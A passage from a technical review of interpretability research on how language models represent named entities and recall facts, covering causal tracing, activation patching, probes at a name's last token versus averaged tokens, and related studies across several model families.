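A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. For example, it can guess that someone with a Korean-sounding name lives in Korea. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected for GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 of them could be answered from such cues, and that 365 concerned entities too obscure for the model to have memorized.

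They built new test sets that separate four situations. For exact recall, the model had to answer correctly about a well-known entity, consistently across paraphrases and with no obvious cue in the wording. For heuristics, they used invented names, which the model can't have learned anything about. Guesses were answers of the right type that changed from one paraphrase to another. The last set was ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word was not a fact. The table shows the largest loss of probability from each kind of attention knockout in GPT-2 XL.

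| Type of completion | Clear MLP peak at the name's last token | Loss from blocking the name | Loss from blocking other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Yes | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristics | No | Close to none | 20% |
| Guesswork | No | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | No | 7% | 50% |

Causal tracing on Llama 2 7B and 13B led to the same conclusions. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the first three types in equal parts, the average again showed a clear peak at the last token of the name, even though two-thirds of the examples had no such peak.

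For facts that the model has memorized, the case for the last token is stronger than the original averages suggested. But the averages were weak evidence about guesses, and a study that selects prompts only by whether the answer is correct will mix guesses with memorized facts. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL is also narrow, with 1,322 prompts built from 191 facts, and the filters for heuristics miss some cases. The results for invented names suggest a difference between familiar and unfamiliar entities that matters for predicting hallucination.

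### What the question contributes

The other words in the prompt do more than specify what to look up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, repeated causal tracing with the noise on the words that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of", and left the name intact. In GPT-2 XL, the effect averaged 2.23 percentage points across layers at the last of these words, and no more than 0.06 anywhere else. They then scored that position with a version of the attributes rate that counts typical answers to the question. The rate rose until about layer 36 of 48, mostly because of MLPs. So the model seems to build up a list of plausible countries at "of", as well as the person's attributes at the end of the name.

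In these prompts, the last word of the relation is also the last word of the input, where the model has to produce its answer. The experiment therefore can't separate what the relation contributes from what that position would show regardless. The experiment does explain a side effect of ROME. When Liu and colleagues used ROME to change the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model also gave British answers to questions about his wife. An edit at the end of the name takes effect before the model has read the question, so it can easily change the answers to other questions about the same person.

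A model can therefore answer correctly even when the answer cannot be decoded from the hidden state at the name. If the model reaches "Germany" by combining a list of countries with a weak hint from the name, a probe at the name's last token may find only the hint.

### Names that the model resolves early, or not at all

Meng and colleagues published several traces that break the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the first word triggers the recall of Microsoft and the information seems to pass on through "Media", so the last word is not decisive. For "Mitsubishi Electric", restoring the state at "Mitsubishi" brings back Tokyo as the location of the headquarters, while restoring the state at "Electric" slightly lowers the probability of that answer. In both names the distinctive word comes first, and the later words add little useful information. But a meaningless last token can still be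 decisive. For the file system "NTFS", the model recalls Microsoft at the final letter.

Other exceptions look more like guesses. The model's prediction of where the French writer Madame de Montesson died depends mainly on "Madame", which suggests that the model inferred the place from a French title. In another trace, no token of the name matters much, and the model appears to predict "piano" because the prompt contains "performing".

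Geva and colleagues found a possible route for such cases in the attention heads' weights. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head maps a single token of the name directly to the answer. For example, `iPod` in "iPod Classic" maps to Apple, and `van` in "Philippus van Limborch" maps to Amsterdam.

The exceptions are probably a minority among facts of this type, because leaving only the last token of the name open usually preserved the prediction. But they depend partly on the kind of name. Company and product names often begin with the distinctive word, so a study of brands that reads only the last token could miss more than a study of people would. Running the same probe on every token of the name takes little compute and would show whether it does.

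### Multilingual models

Later work has tested whether the pattern holds outside English-centred GPT models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traced facts through three models in up to eleven languages. EuroLLM, a decoder, has an early MLP site at the last token of the name, and the pattern is much the same in every language tested. XGLM, also a decoder, has no such site, even in English.

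The third model, mT5, has an encoder that reads the prompt in both directions and a decoder that writes the answer. It also shows an effect at the last token of the name, spread over all the encoder's layers, but the effect at the first token is almost as large. In the two decoder-only models, the extraction step also varies by language. MLPs at the end of the prompt often produce the answer without attention extracting it first, but in English attention dominates, as it does in GPT-2 XL.

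XGLM shows that a causal mask alone does not make a model add the facts at an early site. A model can also add them later or spread them over several positions.

### Diffusion models and the causal mask

Masked diffusion language models allow a direct test of whether a model needs a causal mask to hold facts about an entity at the last token of its name. They begin with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill these in over several steps. Like encoders, they have no causal mask, so the first token of a name could hold as much information as the last.

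In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) ran causal tracing on five masked diffusion models and on autoregressive models (ordinary left-to-right decoders) of matching size. They added a block of eight blanks to each prompt and measured the probability of the correct answer at the first blank. The diffusion models' weights came from different sources, which matters for interpreting the result.

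| Diffusion model | Starting point | Position with the strongest early effect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | None (new training) | Last token of the name |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | LLaDA-8B | Last token of the name |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, autoregressive | Last token of the name |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | Llama 2 7B, autoregressive | Last token of the name |
| DiffuGPT-m | GPT-2 medium, autoregressive | First token of the name |

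Dream and DiffuLLaMA could have inherited the early site from the models they started from, so they are weak evidence about whether it needs a causal mask. LLaDA is stronger evidence because its developers trained it from scratch without one. Its early site is in the MLPs of the early and middle layers at the last token of the name, as in Llama 3. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that deletes MLP outputs, ranked the layers in nearly the same order. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training, so it does not independently confirm the result.

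The causal mask is therefore not the only possible cause of the pattern, but it may still strengthen it. Park and Jo expressed each effect as a share of the probability that the noise had removed, and compared facts on which the paired models were equally confident. At its peak, LLaDA recovered only 18 to 57 per cent as much as Llama 3, and Dream recovered 41 to 72 per cent as much as Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. One would expect a weaker and more spread-out effect if other positions can hold the same information. But LLaDA and Llama 3 also differ in their training data, and Dream's additional training changed more than its mask. The facts were the 1,209 from Meng and colleagues, a set that mixes recall with guesses, and matching on confidence only partly corrects for that.

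It is still unexplained why a model without a causal mask favours the last token. One possibility is that the last word of an English name tends to be the most informative, as surnames are. Another is that models learn to use the end of a name as a marker that the name is complete. Names whose distinctive word comes first, such as "Mitsubishi Electric" or people's names in languages that put the family name first, could help to distinguish these explanations. The first would be the better explanation if LLaDA's early site moved to the distinctive word, and the second if it stayed at the last token.

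## Recovering an entity's name from its last token or from all its tokens

The last token of a name can supply facts about an entity, such as the city a tower stands in, but the erasure results give some reason to doubt that it also identifies the name itself. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) gave models a single vector taken from a name and had them write the name out. The average of all the name's tokens was better than the last token for recovering names, while the last token was better for recovering facts.

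### A learned prompt for names

The test resembles the one in which Kaplan and colleagues had a model repeat a word, but a learned vector replaces the written instruction. Morand and colleagues run a sentence through the model and save $z^{\ell}$, the hidden state at the last token of a name after layer $\ell$. They then start a new run in which the model receives only two vectors in place of token embeddings. One is $z^{\ell}$ and the other is a task vector $\theta_\ell$, which they train to make the model produce the name:

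$$\theta_\ell = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(z,\,w)} \log P\left(w \mid z^{\ell}, \theta\right)$$

Here $w$ is the name as it appeared in the sentence. Each layer has its own task vector, and the model's weights stay fixed. In Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model from 2023, the task vector has only 2,560 numbers, so it can store little about the thousands of individual names in the training data, though it can still learn which kinds of names are likely.

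The names come from CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news texts with labelled people, places and organizations. The test set has about 11,000 mentions of 2,521 entities, and 87 per cent of the mentions take two or more tokens. Only an exact match counts. Of the nine models, which had up to 7 billion parameters, the best recovered up to 65 per cent of the names, using vectors from the middle layers.

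As a baseline, the embedding of the last token alone is enough to recover 33 per cent of names with Phi-2, even though it contains nothing about the earlier tokens. Single-token names can account for only about 13 of those percentage points, so the model must predict the other names from how they end. With vectors from layer 20, Phi-2 recovers 64 per cent, so about half of its success depends on information the layers have added from the name's earlier tokens or the rest of the sentence.

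Exact match also understates how often the vector identifies the entity. In a random sample of 20 failures, Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon" and "John Major" for "Major". More often it wrote a similar but wrong name, such as "Changsha" for "Wenchang", or "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini", another Italian footballer.

### Why frequency matters more than length

Morand and colleagues grouped the test names by their number of tokens and by how often they occur in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Rare names tend to be longer, but frequency had a larger effect than length. The models could recover a frequent name from its last token almost as if the whole name were one item in the vocabulary.

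A rough calculation suggests why. If a model has learned 100,000 names, all equally likely, identifying one takes $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, however long the name is. Specifying three arbitrary tokens from Phi-2's vocabulary of 51,200 takes $3 \log_2 51{,}200 \approx 47$ bits. The vector for a learned name only has to identify it, because the weights can supply the spelling, but the vector for a name that hardly appeared in training has to encode the tokens themselves.

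A control experiment fits this explanation. Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts, each ending at the end of a word, and trained new task vectors. Phi-2 recovered only 9 per cent of these sequences. The comparison slightly favours names, because some of them have only one token. But even if Phi-2 had recovered every one-token name, it would have needed to recover about 60 per cent of the longer ones to reach its overall 65 per cent.

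Morand and colleagues optimized a vector, starting from noise, to make the model write a chosen name. They succeeded for almost any name of reasonable length, so the low score is not due to a lack of space in the vector. The model could evidently read more tokens from one vector than it normally stores there.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* provides similar evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the output of single attention heads into a run where the earlier text had been replaced, and measured the probability of the second token of an upcoming name. Some heads raised this probability, which suggests they carry more of the name than its next token. For random sequences, the largest effect was at least three times smaller in all four models.

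### Copying the name from its sentence

Morand and colleagues repeated the test with the original sentence in front of the task vector, so the model could copy the name. Exact match for Phi-2 at layer 20 rose from 64 to 93 per cent. They conclude that models do not generally store the whole name at its last token.

The 64 per cent score supports that conclusion better than the 93 per cent score. Once the name is in the input, the vector only needs to indicate which name to copy, so the higher score is weak evidence of what the vector contains. Finding where the name begins and ends is the harder part. With random three-token sequences, the model only had to find the right token and copy it with the two before it, yet it succeeded just 19 per cent of the time.

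Models seem to encode where names begin and end. Morand and colleagues found that ToMMeR detectors built on models of 14 million to 15 billion parameters place these boundaries in largely the same positions. Copying a name from context is partly a different ability from recalling it. A task vector trained with the sentence present scored 41 per cent when the sentence was removed, and one trained without the sentence scored only 15 per cent when it was added.

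### The average of all the name's tokens

For a name at positions $s$ to $e$, with $k = e - s + 1$ tokens, the average is

$$\bar z^{\ell} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=s}^{e} z_i^{\ell}$$

At the embedding layer of Phi-2, the average of a name's token embeddings recovers 51 per cent of names, against 33 per cent for the last token's embedding. This is unsurprising, since the average includes every token of the name. But averaging loses the tokens' order, because vectors have the same sum in any order. For example, the model wrote "YALIT" for "ITALY".

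The last token at a middle layer gives better recovery than the averaged embeddings, up to 64 per cent, so it must hold more than a mixture of the name's pieces. However, Morand and colleagues found that averaging also generally helped in the later layers. They trained a linear map to "clean" each vector before inserting it, which improved recovery for both the last token and the average. But the map has about 6.6 million parameters in Phi-2, which gives it far more capacity than the task vector to learn particular names.

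Some methods fall between the two. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 ways to summarize a passage as one vector, includes averaging over the tokens of named entities and averaging over the final subword of each word. If "Eiffel Tower" is split into `Eif`, `fel` and `_Tower`, the second method would use only `fel` and `_Tower`.

### Why facts favour the last token

The ranking reverses when the target is a fact. Morand and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vector of a landmark to the vector of its country,

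$$z_{\text{country}} \approx W z_{\text{landmark}} + b$$

and used the task vector to write out the result. They kept only facts that the model knew and trained on 50 examples. With the last token, the map gave the exact country for 74 per cent of the test landmarks. Averaging made the results worse, and so did cleaning. They found similar results for other relations, including people's native languages.

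The causal mask explains much of the difference. Separating out the last token gives

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{k}\, z_e + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=s}^{e-1} z_i$$

The earlier positions probably contain few facts about the entity, but each contains information that helps identify its own token. Averaging therefore adds spelling information from every position while diluting the facts at the last one. Because $k$ varies from name to name, a linear map can't undo the dilution with one fixed scale, and 50 examples are too few to learn which parts of the earlier states to ignore. More training data might narrow the gap.

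Cleaning also hurt results when Morand and colleagues applied it to the last token alone, so position can't be the whole explanation. They trained the cleaning map only to recover names, so nothing in its training made it preserve other information. A single state can hold a name and other information in different directions. Feucht and colleagues also tried their vector arithmetic on meanings, testing whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" landed nearest to "Beijing". Raw last-token states gave the right answer 47 per cent of the time, and states transformed with the weights of the concept heads did so 80 per cent of the time. A vector that works well for recovering one kind of information may need a different map to recover another.

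### The Entity Lens

A trained task vector works on any hidden state, not just the one at a name's last token. Morand and colleagues use this to build the Entity Lens, which produces a whole name, whereas the logit lens gives a single token. They applied it to Phi-2's hidden states for the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At "Lights", the lens gave "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26. At "landmark", it gave "Eiffel Tower" at the last layer.

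The lens often returns an ordinary word, such as "iconic", but it can also produce a name when the text contains none. It gave "U.S. News & World Report" from the embedding of "The", and "the United States of America" from the embedding of "of". These embeddings contain no context, so the names come from the model's associations with common words. The "Eiffel Tower" reading is also ambiguous, because the last layer mostly prepares the next token. One token earlier, at "iconic", the ordinary logit lens already gave `E`, so the model may have been predicting the words "Eiffel Tower". Running the lens on the embedding layer as a baseline would help separate what the model has computed from what it associates with the token. Morand and colleagues describe the lens as a preliminary demonstration.

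### How erasure and recovery fit together

The linear probes of Feucht and colleagues soon fail to identify a name's tokens from its last position, yet a model can often write the whole name from there. With ordinary text, the probes do better and the model does worse.

| What ends at the position | Linear probes for single tokens (Llama-2-7b) | Model writes the whole sequence (Phi-2) |
|---|---|---|
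| A name | Accuracy drops sharply in early layers | Up to 65% |
| Ordinary text | Accuracy declines gradually | 9% for three tokens |

These results show that the last position retains the name even though it loses the name's tokens. They fit well with the last position holding a single vector that identifies a known name. A general linear probe can't decode the name from this vector, but the model can use the vector to spell the name from memory. This account also explains why frequent names are easier to recover, why the model writes "Yangon" for "Rangoon", and why many errors are names of similar people.

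Alternatively, the model may keep every token in a format that linear probes miss. That would explain the success with names, but the recovery rate for random sequences should then be far higher than 9 per cent, unless the model uses this format only for names. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different sequences, including random ones, almost always produce different states. Given the 9 per cent recovery rate, the model can turn little of that difference back into text, at least with a single task vector.

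Some errors suggest that the last token's state retains information about individual pieces. From last-token states at layer 15, Phi-2 produced "GLIS" for "IGLS" and "Hlad" for "Lahd". A vector that only identified a known name would be unlikely to produce the right letters in the wrong order. Most plausibly, the model identifies familiar names as units and carries over incomplete information about the pieces of unfamiliar ones.

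The two experiments used different models, and Feucht and colleagues note that they tested only known entities. Running the probes and the task vectors on the same names in one model would be a better test. If a code for the whole name replaces the tokens, erasure should be strongest for names the model can write out. If erasure is just as strong for names the model can't write out, it may be a general response to the end of a word.

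### Reading the name a second time

Because of the causal mask, the words after a name come too late to affect its last token. In "Georgia borders Alabama", that includes the evidence that Georgia is the American state. Feeding the sentence in twice solves this without changing the model. If the sentence has $n$ tokens and the name ends at position $e$, the hidden state at the second mention is

$$h_{n+e} = f(t_1, \dots, t_n,\, t_1, \dots, t_e)$$

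so it can draw on the full sentence through the first copy.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether models use this access. They compared the states at the beginnings of sentences that started identically but ended differently. Those states would be identical in a single reading, but in the second copy they were typically more similar when the endings meant the same thing, so information from the endings had reached them.

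In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned decoders to label names in CoNLL-2003. Repeating the input once raised the F1 score from 77.9 to 93.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 73.3 to 92.2 for Qwen3-8B. Removing the causal mask from Mistral-7B during fine-tuning also gave 93.7. But they trained the classifier on the first token of each word, so without repetition it would have to label "Mandelbrot" from `Mand`. Part of the gain comes from adding information from the rest of the word. The last token already has that information after a single reading, so repetition would probably help less with a classifier trained on the last token.

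Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, used the second mention to test whether models keep entities apart. They collected about 164,000 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities and took the last token of each name in the second copy. For each entity they computed the average of its mentions, then assigned every mention to the nearest average. If $C$ is the set of an entity's true mentions and $K$ the set assigned to it, then

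$$\text{purity} = \frac{|K \cap C_{\max}|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{|K \cap C|}{|C|}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the set of mentions of whichever entity is most common in $K$. They combined the two into an F1 score, plotted it against the difficulty of the names, and reported the area under that curve (a different measure from AUROC).

For names that can refer to several entities, such as "Oxford", the five models scored 0.80 to 0.89 at their best layers. For entities with several names, they scored 0.66 to 0.84. Llama-2-7b rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8 on ambiguous names, and from 0.29 to 0.82 on entities with several names. Its score on entities with several names fell to 0.64 by the last layer, so an early-to-middle layer is better for matching different names of one entity.

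Some of these scores are less impressive when compared with the baselines. Random vectors scored 0.67 on ambiguous names, because giving every mention its own vector separates entities by accident. On entities with several names, FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.61, close to GPT-2's 0.66. Sakata and colleagues also reduced the states to 20 dimensions, using the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities. The scores therefore show that a few directions contain the information, but they don't show that the raw states form neat clusters.

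When Sakata and colleagues averaged all the subwords of each name instead of using only the last, the trends were nearly identical. Averaging did better for Llama-2-7b at the embedding layer on entities with several names, much as it did when Morand and colleagues recovered names from embeddings. The near-tie in later layers may be partly due to the repetition. In the second copy, even the first subword can draw on the complete name, so the averaged positions differ less than they would in a single reading. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that averaging is harmless in ordinary text.

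Sakata and colleagues report no scores for a single reading, so their results do not show how much the repetition helped. Using the second mention makes sense for linking names to entities when the full text is available. To learn what a model had represented when it first reached a name, a researcher has to read the first mention, because the second also reflects the text between the two.

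## Reading the entity's token or the end of the prompt

In the prompt "The capital of France is", a researcher can read the model's hidden state at "France", where the name ends, or at "is", where the model predicts the answer. Both positions have access to the name. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested which position determines the answer by changing the hidden state at one position at a time. The state at "France" determined the answer in the early and middle layers, and the state at "is" determined it in the late layers.

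### Swapping France for Japan

Agarwal used activation patching on pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". Patching a hidden state from the Japan run into the France run succeeds if the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo".

The 83 pairs came from eight kinds of prompt. Two kinds ask for a country's capital or official language. The others ask for things like the past tense of a verb or the symbol of a chemical element, so an "entity" in these results can also be a word like "walk" or "gold".

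| Position of the swapped state | Success in early and middle layers | Success in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| The entity ("France") | 90–100% | 2–4% |
| The end of the prompt ("is") | About 2.4% | 88–97% |

2.4 per cent of 83 pairs is two pairs, so early swaps at the end of the prompt almost never worked. Control of the answer passed from one position to the other at layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 24 to 26 in Phi-2 and around 32 in Qwen2.5-3B.

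### The question takes effect before the entity

Before that point, the end of the prompt already carries information about the question. Agarwal also swapped states there between prompts that ask different questions about the same country. If the state from "The official language of France is" makes the model answer "French" to the capital prompt, it has carried over the question. The table gives the onset of each kind of control. Agarwal defines onset as the first tested layer where swaps succeed more than 40 per cent of the time and still do at the next tested layer.

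| Model | Layers in model | Onset for the relation | Onset for the entity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

Geva and colleagues had found the same order in two GPT models by blocking attention. The order is more certain than the size of the gap, because Agarwal tested only every other layer and the relation's onset depends heavily on the threshold. In Llama-3-8B, that onset moves from layer 4 to layer 14 as the threshold rises from 20 to 50 per cent, which shrinks the gap from 14 layers to 6. The entity's onset moves by no more than two layers in any model. Control by the relation therefore builds up gradually, while control by the entity arrives within a few layers.

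Agarwal tested whether the state carries the question or a ready-made answer by putting the state from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. A state that carried only the question would produce "French", while one that carried the answer would produce "Japanese". At the best middle layer of each model, 79 to 86 per cent of such swaps transferred only the question, and at most 11 per cent copied the answer. Copied answers became common only in later layers. Random vectors almost never produced either result, and putting a prompt's own state back left the answer unchanged at least 99.2 per cent of the time.

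In another control, states from unrelated prompts also overwrote the answer when swapped in at late layers, in 92 to 97 per cent of cases at the most sensitive layer. By then, the state at the end of the prompt largely determines the next word. A successful late swap from France to Japan therefore shows that this state leads to "Tokyo", but not that it still contains "Japan" or anything else about the country.

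### Control of the answer is not the same as readability

Agarwal describes information about the entity as available early at its own token and committed late at the end of the prompt. When the entity is a single token, a swap before the first layer replaces the embedding of "France" with that of "Japan", and the model then processes the Japan prompt. A swap in the earliest layers is therefore almost guaranteed to succeed. Its success shows that the model can still look up Tokyo, so "available" does not imply that Tokyo is already present at "Japan".

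Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, came closer to testing when the fact itself is ready. They froze the entity's state after a given layer by copying it into every later layer at the same position, then looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. This was layer 9 for their example prompt, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and an early to middle layer for most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. After that layer, the entity's position needs no further processing for that question, although the end of the prompt may still need processing before the model can produce the answer.

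Late swaps at the entity fail because a swapped state can affect the end of the prompt only through attention in later layers, either directly or through a position in between. If attention has finished carrying information about France to the end of the prompt by layer 22, a swap at layer 24 comes too late. A swap at the entity after the last layer must fail in any model because no attention remains, even if the swapped state contains all the model's information about Japan and a probe could read it there.

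Attention knockout results fit this explanation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, found that blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the entity and the relation hurt recall most in layers 10 to 20.

Early failures at the end of the prompt are just as ambiguous. Suppose the state at "is" contains a trace of "Japan" by layer 8. After the swap, later layers can still read "France" from its own position, which can override the trace. Agarwal's results therefore show when each position controls the answer, but they can't show that a probe would fail at the other position. They are still useful for choosing layers. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt at layer 14 reads a state that already reflects the question but does not yet fix the country.

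### One entity, two questions

What a position can hold at all depends on the order of the text. Take two prompts that begin with the same name:

- "France's capital is"
- "France's official language is"

Because of the causal mask, the state at "France" is the same in both prompts and cannot reflect which question will follow, while the states at "is" can differ. In the capital prompt, the state at "is" has to lead to "Paris" but doesn't need to contain the language. This fits the low attributes rate that Geva and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt.

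For some labels, this puts a ceiling on what a probe at the entity can achieve. Suppose the label is whether the model answers a question correctly, and each entity comes with two questions. The probe has to give the same prediction for both. If the labels differ for a share $d$ of the entities, it gets exactly one of the two right in each of those cases, so

$$\text{accuracy at the entity} \le 1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

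With $d = 0.3$, no probe at the entity can exceed 85 per cent, however well the model represents the entity. A probe at the end of the prompt doesn't have this limit, which is one reason to predict errors after the question. For a label that depends only on the entity, such as the continent a country lies in, $d$ is zero and the limit does not apply.

### Putting the question first

The ceiling doesn't apply when the question comes before the name. In "The capital of France is", the state at "France" can draw on "capital". Agarwal's prompts have this order, and the swaps at the entity were only between prompts with the same question, so their success doesn't show that the same state would work for another question. To test that, one could replace the state at "France" in "The official language of France is" with the state at "Japan" from the capital prompt, and see in which layers the answer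 becomes "Japanese".

There is good evidence that models use a date from earlier in the prompt when they process an entity. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year. They copied the state at the last token of the name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. In all four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answer for the first year became more likely and the answer for the second became less likely. Answers for other years barely changed. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

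Most of the change in the state was specific to the entity, not just a record of the year that later layers could combine with the name. Niwa and colleagues estimated a general shift for each year from other people and organizations, and that shift reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. In effect, the model had begun to compute who Ronaldo played for in 2010 by the end of his name.

Information about the year also reaches the end of the prompt directly, without passing through the name. Niwa and colleagues allowed only the name, only the end of the prompt, both or neither to attend to the year. The effects of the name alone and the end of the prompt alone added up almost exactly to the effect of both together in three of the models, and fell 7 per cent short in the fourth. The share of the effect that passed through the name was 64 to 75 per cent for questions about political offices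 and 20 to 46 per cent for questions about sports teams. A researcher who read only the name's last token would therefore see much more of the year's effect in questions about political offices than in questions about sports teams.

These prompts put the year before the name and the relation after it, so they test only a condition on the question, not the whole question. Niwa and colleagues also did not compare the two orders, because English sentences that put the year after the name and keep the answer last are unusual.

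When the order of a prompt is fixed, repeating part of it can help, as it did for names. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) repeats the answer options in multiple-choice prompts, placing the second copy after the passage that the question is about.

### What reaches the end of the prompt

Much of the information that collects at the end of the prompt does not come directly from the entity. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to tell which of five relations, such as parent and child, links two entities in a sentence. They applied the probes just before the model wrote the second entity. The probes were right about 90 per cent of the time when they used what each attention head had brought to that position from the whole text, and 60 to 65 per cent of the time when they used only what the heads had brought from the last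 token of the first entity. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

When a question requires several facts to be chained together, the end of the prompt may encode people the question never names. To name the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, for example, a model has to work out who the instructor is. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on facts about invented people and asked them questions with up to four such steps. They then probed every layer at every token for the person reached at each step. Only the last token encoded all four people. Patching showed that the model used them in order, with the first person mattering mostly in the first layer and later ones in deeper layers.

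The questions put the relations first ("Who is the instructor of the teacher of..."), so the models had all the information they needed once they reached the name. They still did the computation after the name, so the causal mask does not explain this result. But these models learned only an artificial set of facts, and larger models trained on ordinary text behave differently.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes to read GPT-J and Llama-3-8B on real questions with two to four steps. They found the intermediate entities at both the last token of the name in the question and the last token of the prompt. But the entity named in the question was rarely readable at the end of the prompt. On two-step questions in Llama-3-8B, it first appeared there at layer 29 on average, compared with layer 5 at its own token. A probe meant to identify whom a question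 is about should therefore read the name's own token.

Some of the early readings are hard to reconcile with the swaps. On four-step questions, Liu and colleagues could read the final answer at the end of the prompt from about layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, long before layer 20, where Agarwal found that the entity begins to determine the answer. They interpret the early reading as an intuition-like signal that helps the model select an answer. A more modest explanation is that the model can often guess a likely answer, such as a large country, from the question's wording, without any information about the person. Liu and colleagues also warn that Patchscopes output from shallow layers is noisy. Replacing the name with that of a person who has a different answer would show how much of the early signal depends on the entity.

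### Traits at the ends of sentences

Facts about an entity often come from the text rather than from the model's memory. If a story introduces George before saying that he is patient, the trait can't be read at the last token of his name in that introduction, because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for such traits at the full stops of the sentences that follow. Their prompts described eight characters in four sentences each, and every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. They read layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers.

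At the full stops within a character's description, the probe identified that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable far into the text.

The model represents the current and previous character in different directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. The probe's weights for the two had a correlation of only 0.11. A probe with one set of weights averaged 29.7 per cent across all characters and positions, while one that could use either of two sets reached 47.0 per cent. A probe trained at an entity's own tokens may therefore fail at a later token because the same information is represented there in a different direction.

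Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses these later copies, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They took a list with no tall character, replaced the states at Alice's tokens with states from a list where she was tall, and asked the model whether any character was tall. The model became more likely to say yes. Bob's tokens also carry Alice's trait, but replacing the states there instead had virtually no effect. The test is fairly strong, since a single copy of "tall" should have been enough for a yes if the model used it.

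The copies do affect some answers, however. When the question was who came after Alice, changing what Bob's tokens held about the previous character changed the answer. This also affected whether the model reported that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Because the same information at the same tokens can affect the answer to one question but not another, a claim that a model "uses" a position should name the question.

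How far such information spreads also depends on the text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probes for the changing state of objects in two kinds of text. In descriptions of beakers, probing for one beaker's state at the words for a different beaker barely beat a baseline without a language model. In a text adventure, probing for an object's state at the mention of a different object was only 1 to 3 per cent worse than probing at the mention of the object itself.

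### Copying a name from the context

The clearest evidence against looking for an entity at later tokens comes from a task that requires no factual recall. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts that state a name and then ask for it. One prompt, for example, introduces Einstein as a friend and then asks for the friend's name. They set selected attention weights to zero and left the other weights in that step unchanged.

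When the end of the prompt could read every word except the name, almost every answer was wrong. If the words after the name had stored it, the model should sometimes have been able to retrieve it from them. From this, He and colleagues conclude that the context generally does not store the entity.

The other words still mattered. When He and colleagues stopped them from attending to the name but let the end of the prompt attend to it, nearly half of the answers referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt types, the model often gave a wrong name or none, and its attention to the name fell sharply in the late layers. Restoring that attention to its normal strength corrected almost all of these failures. So in those prompts, the words around a name help the model attend to it later.

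He and colleagues report an exception. When they added a true description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", the model named him more often, even though it could not read his name from the end of the prompt. A false description did not help, and neither did "a human". They take this to mean that closely associated, true descriptions can store the entity. But guessing would give the same pattern, because a model asked to name a physicist may well output "Einstein", whereas "an athlete" or "a human" gives no useful hint. One could test for guessing by replacing the name with a placeholder, keeping the description, and counting how often the model still gives the right name.

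The main result is compatible with the evidence that attributes appear at later tokens, because He and colleagues tested whether the model could reproduce a name, not whether a probe could find a trait. It agrees well with *Slot Machines*, where the model also used an entity's own tokens to answer direct questions, even though a probe could read the trait at other tokens. The exact name seems to stay at the entity's own tokens, while some information about the entity moves to later ones. Both studies used Qwen3 models, so this division could be less clear in other model families.

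### A probe at two tokens of the answer

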